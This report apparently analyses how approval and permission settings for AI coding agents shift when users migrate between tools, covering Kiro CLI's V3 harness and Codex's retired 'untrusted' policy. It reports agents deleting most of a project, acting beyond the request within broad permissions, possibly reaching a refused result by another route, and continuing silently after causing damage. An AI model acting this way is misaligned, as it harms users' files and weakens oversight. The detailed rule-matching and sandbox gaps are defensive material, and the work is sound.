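Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to disable the sandbox. A successor that adds safeguards can therefore lead some users to turn protections off and end up with fewer than they had before.

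### From approving to interrupting

Users who approve fewer actions may still pay as much attention. Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted Claude during a turn, which is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

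That is plausible, and it is a good reason not to treat every automatic approval as neglect. But the two rates don't measure the same thing at different skill levels, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing and so has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions are also unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's sample, which Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

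The most experienced users are also unusual. Someone who signed up after mid-September and reached 750 sessions by the report's publication in February averaged about five a day, and people who disliked the tool had presumably left by then. The pattern was different among Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

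Watching works as a safeguard only if the user is present and recognizes trouble in time. Few people watch a terminal for 45 minutes, yet the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Much of this skill may also be specific to one tool. An experienced user knows roughly how long a task should take, which kinds of work the old agent tends to get wrong, and which line of the display to glance at. A successor with a different display or model makes some of that knowledge obsolete. If the user relies mainly on that knowledge for oversight, she loses more than a beginner who still reads each prompt.

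### Exceeding the request within the rules

Users can also misjudge what an approval covers. Salerno and colleagues heard several accounts of agents that did more than the user wanted while staying within their permissions. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README. Both users were thinking about the task, but the permissions they gave defined where the agent could act.

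Frequent prompts in the old tool may have hidden this difference. A user who grants broad access but still sees each edit can stop the agent when it reaches the wrong project. If she grants the same access to a tool that prompts less often, the agent can use all of it.

One interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, as agents often do after a refusal, or it may have reached the forbidden result by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell which from the lack of prompts, and a user who assumed it meant the agent was complying would not have investigated.

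These are recollections from volunteers, some of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and online communities, so they don't show how common such events are. Zhong and colleagues collected a larger set of 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files. Most came from GitHub's issue pages. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Zhong's team labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and checked its output.

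Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the consequences clear; some involved both. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Harness failures contributed to 218 reports and model mistakes to 168, so closer attention from users would have addressed only some of the damage.

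The agents rarely warned anyone. In 68% of the cases where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but that figure is surely too high for agents in general, because people seldom report damage they haven't found. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users could not fully recover the data.

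Zhong and colleagues propose a file system, YoloFS, that depends less on what users expect. It holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user reviews and accepts them. While the agent works, YoloFS asks the user only about access that no rule covers, such as an attempt to read a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup and needed less user input. A period without prompts is much safer for the user's files under such a system, but not for anything the agent sends over the network.

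### Deciding in advance

Standing rules seem to avoid both fatigue and changing defaults, because the user decides once and the tool applies the decision later. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, involving things like email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions were overreach: they went beyond what the user had requested, such as offering to buy a lounge pass or read private messages.

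Each participant used one of Yan's three ways of deciding. In the model-review design, the model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The standing rules could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
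| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules led to fewer prompts than approving every action, but they didn't reliably save time.

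The rules themselves allowed little overreach. Most participants had chosen "ask", so they had to decide again during the day, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. It is unclear why they approved more often than the other groups. They may have felt that they had already set their limits, but the experiment can't confirm this, and the three designs differed in several ways at once.

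Fatigue may not fully explain why participants approved overreach. In the group with a reviewing model, the model passed all seven overreach actions on to the participant, so people saw about half as many prompts and a much higher proportion of bad ones. They still approved overreach about as often as people who saw all 18 prompts. The whole study also took only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop. Some overreach looked helpful, and 88.2% of the group asked to approve every action agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Showing fewer prompts won't stop users from approving actions that seem reasonable when the agent proposes them.

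Yan's model-review design also differs from auto mode in Claude Code because it never blocked anything by itself. A person made the final decision about overreach in all three groups unless a standing rule had settled it. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar in the original sample, where the gap between that group and the group that approved everything was 25.0 points.

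Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, but each person saw only one, so nobody could compare them. Still, a user whose new tool blocks less may not feel any less in control, so a vendor's satisfaction survey after a migration could miss the loss of protection.

### The same users before and after a move

No published study appears to follow the same people from one AI agent to its successor and compare what they check before and after. The closest evidence is a small part of a study by Yu and colleagues, who found 108 reviewers with experience with more than one agent. Across the 75 reviewer-agent pairs with enough reviews, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 percentage points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), but fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, which had only ten pairs.

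This fits the idea that people become lenient toward agents in general rather than toward one product. If so, a user might bring some of that leniency to a successor on the first day. But the data can't establish this, because the reviewers were judging finished code and weren't necessarily switching tools, and Yu and colleagues describe the comparison as underpowered.

The evidence that users carry old beliefs into a new tool therefore comes from pilots and from research into negative transfer. It gives good reason to expect the same of agent users, but it doesn't show how many would be affected or for how long. Trust may carry over as well. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. A successor from the same vendor, or a new model behind an unchanged interface, could benefit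 from that trust before the user has seen how it behaves.

The claim that users overlook missing prompts matters most for oversight but has the least direct support. Testing it would mean identifying actions that required approval in the old tool but don't in the new one, then measuring how soon each user noticed those actions. Anthropic is well placed to do part of this because it can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time, and in August 2026 it changed the default for a large group of users at once. It could compare how often the same people interrupted Claude or reversed its edits in the weeks before and after the change.

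## Permission rules in the move from Amazon Q CLI to Kiro CLI

Users' expectations leave few traces, but their permission rules are stored in files, so the old and new versions can be compared line by line. AWS's terminal coding agent is a useful case because its users have faced two moves within a year. In November 2025, Amazon Q CLI became Kiro CLI, and the permission rules kept their meaning. During 2026, AWS gave Kiro CLI a new harness, V3, which replaced the rule system.

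### The change of name

Kiro (2025) announced Kiro CLI inside Q CLI on 17 November 2025. Users moved by running `q update` or turning on automatic updates. During installation, Kiro CLI copies the user's saved prompts and agents from `~/.aws/amazonq` to `~/.kiro`. An agent here is a configuration file that lists the tools the model may use and the permission rules for them. Kiro CLI also copies the user's list of MCP servers (outside programs that give an agent extra tools), skipping any entry that conflicts with an existing one. The files in Q CLI's `rules` folder go to a new folder called `steering`, but they contain written instructions to the model, not permission rules.

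Much of the old setup still works in Kiro CLI. Users can still type `q` or `q chat`. Kiro CLI renames the tool that runs terminal commands from `execute_bash` to `shell` and the one that writes files from `fs_write` to `write`, but it accepts the old names in existing agents. It also reads a project's `.amazonq` folder and leaves the files there unchanged. According to Kiro's guide for Q CLI users, the new tool "is backwards compatible with Amazon Q Developer CLI".

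The move from Amazon Q CLI to Kiro CLI should allow or block almost nothing new, because the same tools apply the same rules under new names. Any trouble is likely to come later, from having two copies of the rules. If a user adds a command to a deny list in `~/.aws/amazonq` after the move, the new entry may never take effect, because Kiro CLI copied that file only once. Projects could have a similar problem. Kiro CLI saves new agents to a `.kiro` folder, and when a project has both the old folder and `.kiro`, it reads `.kiro`. If it then ignores the whole old folder, saving one new agent would disable the old agents and their deny lists.

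Users can refuse the move by uninstalling Kiro CLI and reinstalling Q CLI 1.19.7, but new features and fixes go only to Kiro CLI.

### A second harness in the same program

V3 arrived more gradually. Kiro's *CLI v3 Early Access*, the release note for version 2.8.0, describes it as a preview that users had to start with `kiro-cli --v3`. The old harness, V2, remained in the same program. Version 2.30.0 began offering some users a switch to V3 at startup. They could switch and upgrade their configuration files, be asked again in about three days, or stop being asked. According to Kiro's *Changelog*, V3 would become the default with CLI 3.0 at the end of October 2026.

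According to Kiro's *CLI commands*, interactive launches since version 3.0.0 start the V3 harness by default on any machine that can run it, unless the user has named another harness. For now, users can go back to the old harness for one session by adding `--v2` to the command, or for all sessions by saving a setting.

The two harnesses read different rules. Under V2, each tool had its own settings. The shell tool had a list of commands to approve automatically and a list to block, and the file tools had similar lists of paths. A setting called `autoAllowReadonly` approved read-only commands such as `git status`, and `denyByDefault` blocked everything the user had not listed.

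V2's command lists used regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns that is precise but easy to get wrong. Kiro's *CLI 2.x reference* gives `git *` as a sample entry in the list of allowed commands. In a regular expression, the star repeats the character before it, so this entry matches "git" followed by any number of spaces. Whoever wrote it was probably thinking of the simpler wildcard notation, where a star stands for any text. V3 uses that notation, so the same entry now allows "git" followed by any text, which may be more than a user should permit.

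### What V3 changes

A V3 rule names a capability, such as reading files (`fs_read`), writing files (`fs_write`) or running terminal commands (`shell`). It can include patterns that limit it to certain paths or commands, and its effect is deny, ask or allow.

| Change | Effect on what runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Per-tool lists become capability rules | Depends on the rule: a deny narrows, an allow can widen |
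| Regular expressions become wildcard patterns | Depends on how the rule is rewritten |
| A deny wins across all scopes | Narrowing |
| Sub-agents need the parent session's permission | Narrowing |
| Approvals saved in an old session do not carry over | Narrowing, until the user approves again |
| Common read-only Git commands run by default | Widening, for users who had not already approved them |

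Capability rules make it harder to leave a file readable by accident. Suppose a user wants to keep the agent away from `.env`, a file where developers often store passwords. With per-tool settings, she had to block it separately in the file reader, the search tool, and every other tool that could open a file. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*, which describes the same change in Kiro's code editor, points out that missing one tool left a gap. A single deny on `fs_read` now covers them all. Shell access is a separate capability. Kiro applies the file rules to shell commands that run inside its local sandbox, so a user who leaves the sandbox off shouldn't rely on this rule to stop `cat .env`.

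Allow rules broaden in the same way, because V3's writing capability includes a `delete_file` tool. If a developer let the old write tool work freely in `src` and now writes an `fs_write` allow rule for the same folder, the agent can also delete source files there without asking.

Scopes are the places a rule can come from. V3 combines Kiro's built-in rules with rules from the employer, the user, the project, the agent's own file and the current session. A deny in any scope overrides an ask, and an ask overrides an allow. Claude Code checks its rules in the same order. V2 evaluated each tool's denies separately, so the change mostly narrows what the agent may do. The built-in rules narrow this further, because no setting can lift them on a user's own machine. The agent can never write to Kiro's permission files, and it must always ask before its file tools write inside `.git`. Protecting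 the permission files prevents the kind of flaw that let a script switch off User Account Control in the Windows 7 test version.

Treating scopes equally can also make permissions less protective. In V2, settings belonged to one agent. The "new approach" shown in Kiro's migration guide is a file in the user's home folder that applies to every project. If a developer moves her deployment agent's allow list there, her code-review agent can use it too, because no scope outranks another and an allow rule in one scope still applies when another scope has no rule on the matter. To keep the rules limited to the deployment agent, she has to leave them in that agent's own file.

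The change for sub-agents, which handle parts of a job for the main agent, is a clearer gain. In V2 a sub-agent could run its own pre-approved tools without a prompt even if the main agent had no such permission. In V3 it can do so only if the parent session's rules also allow the call. When this breaks an existing setup, the guide's remedy is to copy the sub-agent's allow rules into the parent agent or into the user's or project's permissions file. This restores the sub-agent but also gives the main agent permissions it never had. For example, if only a release sub-agent could run `npm publish`, which puts a package on the public registry, the main agent can now run it too.

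### One rule, translated three ways

Take a V2 rule that lets the agent run two harmless Git commands:

`^git (status|log)$`

The `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the beginning and end of the command, and the bar means "or". The rule therefore matches `git status` and `git log` and nothing else. V3's shell patterns have no symbol for "or", so the user needs two rules:

```yaml
rules:
  - capability: shell
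    match: ["git status"]
    effect: allow
  - capability: shell
    match: ["git log"]
    effect: allow
```

One rule that lists both patterns works equally well. The shorter pattern `git *`, which appears in the migration guide's sample file, matches every other Git command as well as these two. The table assumes that the user had no other rules and had not turned on V2's read-only setting.

| Command | Old rule in V2 | Two exact rules in V3 | `git *` in V3 |
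|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `git diff` | Asks | Runs, by default | Runs |
| `git push` | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| `git reset --hard` (discards uncommitted work) | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| `git push --force` | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| `git status; curl example.com` | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Under the exact rules, `git diff` is the only command in the table that the agent can newly run without asking, and it only displays changes. The shortcut also lets the agent publish work, discard uncommitted edits and overwrite shared history without asking.

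Kiro's *Permissions* lists `git status` and `git log` among the commands V3 allows by default, so the safest way to handle the rule in the second row may be to delete it.

The last row shows an improvement in V3, which splits a chained command into its parts and checks each one, so a rule that allows Git does not also allow a `curl` command chained to it. V2 users had to guard against this in the pattern itself. One sample rule in the V2 reference, `^cargo build[^&;]*$`, permits a build command followed by anything except an ampersand or a semicolon. It still allows the pipe symbol, which also chains commands. The simpler `cargo build*` in V3 is safer on this point. V3 also fails closed when it cannot parse a Bash or PowerShell command well enough to check it, blocking the command and telling the agent to rewrite it.

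The same sample file allows `npm *` and `npx *`. The second is probably more dangerous, because `npx` can download and run a package from the public registry, so the rule covers almost any code published there. Kiro's permissions reference shows a more careful rule, which allows `npm *` but excludes `npm publish*`. Excluding `git push*` from `git *` in the same way would miss some pushes, because Git accepts options before the name of the operation, as in `git -C ../website push --force`. It is safer to list the commands the agent needs than the ones it must not run.

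Deny rules also need care, because a copied rule can block less than it used to. Kiro's code editor used to block any command that contained forbidden text, so an entry for `rm -rf` also blocked `sudo rm -rf build`. The new sample rule, `rm -rf *`, matches from the start of the command, so it misses the `sudo` version. A user who converts her old entries to that form needs a separate deny rule for `sudo`, which the sample includes, to keep blocking that command.

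### What the converter does and leaves undone

Few users will translate rules by hand, because V3 has a converter, `/upgrade-agent`. It backs up each agent file and adds V3 rules next to the old settings, so one file works with both harnesses. Since version 2.37, V3 has run this conversion at every launch without confirmation. Kiro's *Upgrading agent configs* suggests turning off automatic conversion where a team shares agent files or keeps them under version control, so that someone can review each conversion first. A separate command previews the changes and warnings without writing anything.

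When a regular expression has no exact wildcard equivalent, the converter errs towards narrower permissions. It drops an allow rule, so V3 asks again. It replaces a deny rule with a broader one or, if nothing comes close, blocks the tool altogether. No single wildcard pattern matches exactly the two commands in the Git rule above, so the converter drops the rule and prints a warning. The user may not notice the missing rule, since V3's defaults allow both commands anyway.

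This caution dates only from version 3.3.0. When earlier converters couldn't translate an allow rule exactly, they could replace it with a wider one. Kiro now redoes those conversions at the next launch, but only in files where nobody has edited the generated rules. An agent converted before 3.3.0 and then edited by hand may still have a wider allow rule than the user originally wrote.

Some things need a person's decision:

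- An agent may combine `denyByDefault` with automatic approval of read-only commands. The two settings conflict, and the converter asks the user to say which she meant.
- V2 had a built-in tool for calling AWS services, and V3 does not. Its replacement is an MCP server, and V3 can also run AWS calls as ordinary shell commands. The old tool's permissions don't govern either route.
- Hooks are scripts that run at set moments, and in V2 a hook could block a tool call before it ran. If the converter can't translate such a hook, a safeguard disappears that a comparison of permission rules alone would never show.

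Since version 2.36, Kiro has warned users in a V3 session when the new rules block something their old settings allowed. It didn't warn them about old denies that no V3 deny covers until version 3.5.0, when V3 was already the default. The converter carries denies over, so this gap affected a limited group, mainly people who had written or edited V3 rules themselves. They needed the second warning more than the first, because a lapsed deny is easier to miss than a new prompt.

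The newer notice treats a deny as covered only if V3 has the identical entry or a rule that blocks everything, so it warns unnecessarily when a broader wildcard already covers it. It also ignores `denyByDefault`.

Keeping two sets of rules in one file avoids Knight Capital's mistake of giving an old setting a new meaning, but the two sets can become inconsistent. Kiro updates the V3 rules when the V2 settings change, but stops once someone has edited the V3 rules by hand. After that, a deny rule added to the V2 settings applies only to V2 sessions until the user copies it to the V3 rules or rebuilds the file, and rebuilding overwrites the manual edits.

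### Old sessions and new approvals

Trying V3 does not put old conversations at risk. V3 stores its sessions separately, and when a user opens a V2 session in V3, Kiro copies it and leaves the original for V2. V2 cannot open V3 sessions, so work done after the switch is available only in V3.

The copy omits the approvals saved in the old session. A user who had told V2 to trust all Git commands for the afternoon must decide again whether to trust them. This is slightly annoying but useful, because the prompts look unfamiliar at that point and she is more likely to read them.

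Her answer may last longer than before, though. When V2 prompted her about a shell command, she could approve the exact command, a partial pattern, the base command (`git *`) or the entire shell tool, and her choice lasted for the session. Since version 2.36, V3's prompt has offered the exact command, a subcommand such as `git stash *`, or the base command, but no longer the entire tool. V3 can also save the answer for the project or for all projects. A user who always picked `git *` because it expired with the session could make it permanent with one more keypress.

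### Why project rules stay outside the repository

V3 stores a project's rules in the user's home folder, under `~/.kiro/workspace-roots/`. Kiro explains in its permissions guide that this prevents a cloned repository from injecting its own rules. If the rules were stored with the code, a stranger could publish a project that allowed every shell command, and that rule would apply on the machine of anyone who downloaded the project and started the agent. However, a team can't share these project rules, including sensible denies, by committing them with the code. Companies on enterprise plans can set deny and ask rules centrally instead.

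The separation isn't complete, because an agent file can contain allow rules and can live in the project's own `.kiro/agents` folder. Since version 2.33, Kiro shows a trust screen when a user starts an interactive V3 session in a new folder, and loads none of the folder's agents, hooks or MCP servers until the user accepts. If the user declines, the program exits. The screen appears only once per folder. It protects people who hesitate over unfamiliar code, but they can't use Kiro on that code without also trusting the folder's agents.

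### Pipelines and the "allow all" rule

The move to V3 is mostly protective for people who work at a terminal and use the converter. The converter drops allow rules it can't match exactly, deny rules cover more than before, and the permissions that most clearly loosen are for read-only commands. It is harder to argue that the move is protective for automated pipelines, where the agent reviews or tests code with nobody there to answer a prompt.

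Many such pipelines used the flag `--trust-all-tools`, which approves everything. For them, the permissions guide offers this file:

```yaml
rules:
  - capability: all
    effect: allow
```

In defence of the sample, a pipeline that already approved everything gains little freedom from it and may even lose some, because V3's built-in denies and asks still apply, and actions that need approval fail when no user is present. The agent still can't rewrite its own permission files.

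But the flag applies to one run and is visible to a colleague reviewing the pipeline's script, while the file sits in the home folder of whichever account runs the agent and covers every later V3 session there. On a disposable machine this makes no difference. On a permanent build server, the file also covers an engineer who logs in to the same account to investigate a failed build, and on a developer's laptop it would remove nearly all prompts. Replacing the flag with the file is also unnecessary, since the guide says the flag still works.

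Replacing the flag with the file can also change which harness runs. The new file is written for V3, but a local pipeline run that names no harness generally stays on V2, with some exceptions. Kiro's *Headless mode* advises naming the harness in every command so that adding or removing `--trust-all-tools` does not change which one runs. A team that follows the migration sample but not this advice may test its setup under one rule system and run it under the other.

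Two of V3's other protections are weaker in pipelines. The trust screen does not appear, so the agent loads whatever configuration the repository contains. If the sandbox is enabled in the settings but cannot start, the run prints a warning and continues without it, unless the command includes `--sandbox`. A pipeline that allows everything and checks outside contributions could therefore load a contributor's agents and hooks and run their commands without a sandbox.

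Kiro's newer advice for pipelines is better because it recommends approving only the tools a job needs. Its example for reviewing code changes on GitHub approves two tools, one for reading files and one for searching them. However, when a sub-agent lacks permission in such a run, the error message ends by suggesting `--trust-all-tools`. An engineer fixing a broken build will see that message before she sees the advice.

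The narrower flag, `--trust-tools`, has become looser too. In V3 it originally matched only exact tool names, but since version 3.3.0 it has also accepted V2's names, some of which cover several V3 tools. An old script may well contain `--trust-tools=write`, which now approves `delete_file` as well. An approved tool can act on files outside the project.

For a pipeline that has to edit, build and test, Kiro suggests two ready-made rule sets that allow far less than everything. Together they permit file changes inside the project, common build tools and Git commands that make changes. A team that doesn't want its pipeline to publish code can block `git push*` with a deny rule, which no allow rule can override.

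## Approval modes removed or renamed in Codex CLI and Antigravity CLI

Kiro's converter can carry many old permission rules into V3 because V3 has close equivalents. OpenAI left no equivalent setting when it retired Codex's `untrusted` approval policy in August 2026. That policy let only known-safe reads run without a prompt. The usual replacement is `on-request`, which OpenAI defines as letting Codex work inside the sandbox and ask when it needs to go beyond it. Whether Codex asks for approval therefore depends mostly on the sandbox rather than on the command, as it did before.

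OpenAI had already been cutting the number of policies. In June 2026 it removed `on-failure`, which ran commands in the sandbox and asked for approval only when one failed, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026), a third-party changelog. In a February note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex source code, OpenAI explained that `on-failure` generally performed worse than `on-request` and that the team wanted fewer, better sandbox configurations. That aim is sensible because users can lose track of modes more easily when there are more of them, but removing a mode disrupts the people who relied on it.

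### How the two policies decide

OpenAI first called the policy `unless-allow-listed`, an accurate name because Codex asked for approval unless the command was on a list. Bolin (2025), in *chore: rename unless-allow-listed to untrusted*, renamed it `untrusted` on the grounds that "trusted" described commands more accurately than "safe". OpenAI defined the list fairly carefully. According to its documentation, even a Git command that normally only reads needed approval if it had a flag that wrote its output to a file or overrode Git's configuration.

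An earlier version of the code, published with the change *fix: prompt for unsafe commands on Windows*, shows the order of the checks for a command that no permission rule covers:

1. If the command is on the known-safe list, run it.
2. If it looks dangerous, as `rm -rf` does, ask the user.
3. Otherwise, `untrusted` asks. In a restricted sandbox, `on-request` runs the command there, unless the agent has requested permission to leave the sandbox.

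The difference comes from the third step. The table shows how these checks apply to five commands when the user has no permission rules. The workspace is writable, which means the sandbox lets the agent change project files but blocks network access.

| Command | `untrusted` | `on-request` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` (lists files) | Runs | Runs | Unchanged |
| `npm test` (runs the project's tests) | Asks | Runs in the sandbox | Widening |
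| `python3 convert.py`, which rewrites 200 project files | Asks | Runs in the sandbox | Widening |
| `rm -rf build` (deletes a folder) | Asks | Asks | Unchanged |
| `curl example.com` | Asks | Asks if the agent requests network access; otherwise the sandbox blocks it | Unchanged |

No row in the table shows a mode becoming more restrictive. The `rm` row is the least certain for current versions, because it is based on the older code and OpenAI's description of `on-request` mentions only the sandbox boundary. The check also depends on how the command is written, so a Python script that deleted the same folder would probably run without a prompt.

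The sandbox limits the damage by stopping the script in the third row from sending the files anywhere, changing anything outside the writable folders or altering the Git history, which Codex keeps read-only. The user can therefore recover committed work but not uncommitted work. Under `untrusted`, they had a chance to consider that risk before the script ran. Someone who switches to `on-request` should commit more often, which OpenAI recommends anyway.

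A cautious user can instead pair `on-request` with a read-only sandbox. This blocks changes the user hasn't approved, but the user must also approve ordinary edits, which OpenAI's manual listed as automatic under `untrusted` in a writable workspace. The pairing also may not restore every prompt, because although the manual lists running commands among the actions that need approval in this combination, the older code ran most commands inside the read-only sandbox without asking. On Windows, however, Codex asked about any command that wasn't known to be safe, because the developers did not consider the read-only sandbox there a real one.

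The change is largest for people who had turned the sandbox off and relied on `untrusted` to prompt them each time. In OpenAI's tests for an earlier version, included in *Don't request approval for safe commands in unified exec*, Codex with full access asked before running a command that wrote a file when set to `untrusted`, but ran it without asking when set to `on-request`. According to a comment in the later code, a user with full access and `on-request` "has indicated we should 'just run' commands". But users who chose `on-request` to replace the retired `untrusted` setting have not indicated this.

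### An error instead of a looser setting

OpenAI did not make that replacement automatically. Codex fails closed on the retired value. In version 0.149.1, Crosley got the same error whether the old value was in the main configuration file, a saved profile or a command-line override. The message includes the setting's name and an instruction to remove it.

An error is right here because no remaining policy behaves the same way. If Codex had silently substituted `on-request`, the developer whose script rewrites 200 files would have discovered the change only when she looked at the files. With the error, she loses a few minutes but knows that something about approvals has changed.

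But failing closed protects her only until she edits the setting, and the messages give her little help in choosing a new value. If she used the command-line flag, Codex lists the remaining values as `on-request` and `never`. Neither does what `untrusted` did, and `never` turns prompts off altogether. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) advises people to switch to "on-request or never" without explaining the difference. Someone repairing a broken script on a deadline may well choose `never` so that prompts can't interrupt it again.

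When Crosley checked the official manual on 24 and 25 August, it had not yet been updated. It still described `untrusted` and used it in a sample configuration. Anyone who copied the sample got the same error, so the outdated page wasted time but did not loosen anyone's approval settings. The configuration reference was further behind, still describing `on-failure` as deprecated two months after an alpha release had removed it.

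Profiles could also fail because of where they were stored. Codex used to let users keep several named profiles as sections of the main configuration file, but it now requires a separate file for each. In Crosley's test, using `--profile safe` while the old section was still there stopped the program before it read the approval policy in that section. The quickest fix is to delete `--profile safe` from the command, but Codex then starts with the user's ordinary defaults, which may be looser than the settings in the `safe` profile.

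### Projects marked untrusted

Codex also uses "untrusted" for a project setting, which OpenAI kept. When a user marks a project as untrusted, for example after downloading a stranger's code, Codex ignores the configuration, hooks and rules that come with it. Crosley warns against replacing every "untrusted" in the configuration files with `on-request`, because that would corrupt the project setting.

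In untrusted projects, the August release asks for approval more often than before. An earlier code change, *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding*, required approval only for commands not known to be safe. The pull request that retired the policy also deleted the known-safe list. According to its description, which Crosley quotes, untrusted projects "now request approval for every command unless an explicit exec policy rule allows it". Exec policy rules are Codex's permission rules for commands. So in a writable workspace, the release let Codex run `npm test` without approval if the user switched to `on-request`, but made it ask before running `ls` if the project was untrusted.

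The narrowing is easy to defend for code from strangers, but the old list avoided prompts for harmless reads. Because an agent reads and lists files constantly, bringing those prompts back could add to the user's approval fatigue.

For a user who wants to approve nearly every command, marking her own project as untrusted is probably the closest substitute for the old policy, but she would lose the project's own configuration and rules. How she fixes the original error may also matter. In the older code, Codex checked the project's trust level only if the user had set no approval policy. If that is still true, removing the `untrusted` line lets the project's trust level decide when Codex asks for approval, while changing the line to `on-request` overrides it. The error message recommends removing the line, but most guides recommend changing it.

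### Rules as a substitute

The other substitute is to write rules for particular commands. OpenAI's *Rules*, which calls the feature experimental, gives each rule one of three decisions. "Allow" runs a matching command without a prompt, "prompt" asks every time and "forbidden" blocks it. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. A user who wants to approve every push can write:

```python
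prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
```

This works for a few commands she can name in advance. It can't recreate `untrusted`, which required approval for every command not on a list. A pattern has to begin with a particular program or a choice of several, and the documentation lists no wildcard that matches every program. If the agent uses a tool she didn't think of, `on-request` with her rules runs it in the sandbox, whereas `untrusted` would have required her approval.

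Rules can also fail to match complicated commands. Codex can split a simple chain such as `git add . && git push` and check each part, but if the command redirects its output or uses variables, Codex treats the whole script as one call to the shell. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for "allow" rules, because a rule that allows `git add` won't approve a whole script that contains it. But a "prompt" rule can miss a command it was meant to catch. The rule above would not match `git push --force > push.log`, because Codex checks the rule against `bash` instead of `git`. In the standard sandbox, the push still can't go out without a prompt, because it needs network access. With full access, the older code would have run it without asking.

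Users in untrusted projects who add "allow" rules to stop the new prompts face a different risk, because those rules also remove the sandbox. Commands on the old known-safe list ran without a prompt but stayed in the sandbox. OpenAI defines "allow" as running the command outside the sandbox without prompting. For example, a rule that allows `git diff`, which normally only displays changes, also matches `git diff --output=../notes.txt`, which writes a file outside the project. Under the old policy, that flag would have triggered a prompt. With the "allow" rule, the command runs without one and outside the sandbox that would have stopped it.

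The command `codex execpolicy check` reports which rules match a given command and which decision applies. Rule files can also include examples that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. A user replacing `untrusted` would benefit from including difficult cases among these examples, such as Git commands with options before `push`.

### The end of `--full-auto`

The command-line flag `--full-auto`, which was removed earlier, was much easier to replace. OpenAI's older manual defined it as shorthand for a writable workspace with `on-request`. This combination is the standard preset for ordinary use. OpenAI deprecated the flag in version 0.128.0 and removed it in 0.147.0 from `codex exec`, the command for running Codex unattended. The release notes list `--sandbox workspace-write` as the replacement, which keeps the same sandbox. A script updated this way should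 have about the same freedom as before.

The flag's name was the main hazard. "Full auto" sounds like a mode without limits and resembles "full access", which removes the sandbox and the prompts. Someone who remembers the name but not what it meant could replace a fairly restricted setting with a nearly unrestricted one.

Some online advice makes this harder. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a blog post about these removals, describes `--full-auto` as having had no approval prompts and dates its removal to a later version than OpenAI's release notes do. For `codex exec`, it recommends adding `--ask-for-approval never`, a flag that `codex exec` rejected in Crosley's test. It also prints permission rules in a format that differs from OpenAI's and states that the first matching rule applies, when Codex actually applies the strictest one. Users would notice if Codex rejected a flag, but they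 would get no such warning about the mistaken rule order, although Codex's real behavior is usually more cautious than the post describes.

### Resumed threads and leftover settings

Codex stopped with an error over the retired policy, but until the same release it gave no warning when it dropped a saved conversation's permission settings. Users can resume a saved conversation, called a thread, or fork it to continue in a new direction. According to the notes for 0.149.0, resumed and forked threads now restore their permission settings "instead of silently falling back to current defaults".

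Suppose a developer normally lets Codex edit her project but switches one thread to read-only while she investigates a fault on a live system. She closes the thread and resumes it the next day. The conversation is still there, so she reasonably assumes the restriction is too. With the bug, Codex could return to her usual settings and edit files without asking. If her defaults were stricter than the thread's settings, the bug could also narrow permissions, but then she would see unexpected prompts.

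Later versions fixed similar problems. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notes, lists another correction to approval settings on resuming or forking in version 0.166.0, on 29 October. On 18 November, version 0.170.0 fixed permission updates and child threads that lost existing sandbox restrictions. It is unclear from the notes how many users these bugs affected or whether any harm followed. They do show that a setting can be correct in the configuration file and still not apply to the user's current session.

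Restoring old settings also has a drawback. If a developer tightens her defaults after a bad experience, a thread she saved the week before may come back with the looser permissions she has just rejected. Kiro V3 instead drops approvals saved in old sessions. Restoring is clearly better for restrictions, so a tool could reasonably keep whichever is stricter, the saved setting or the current one.

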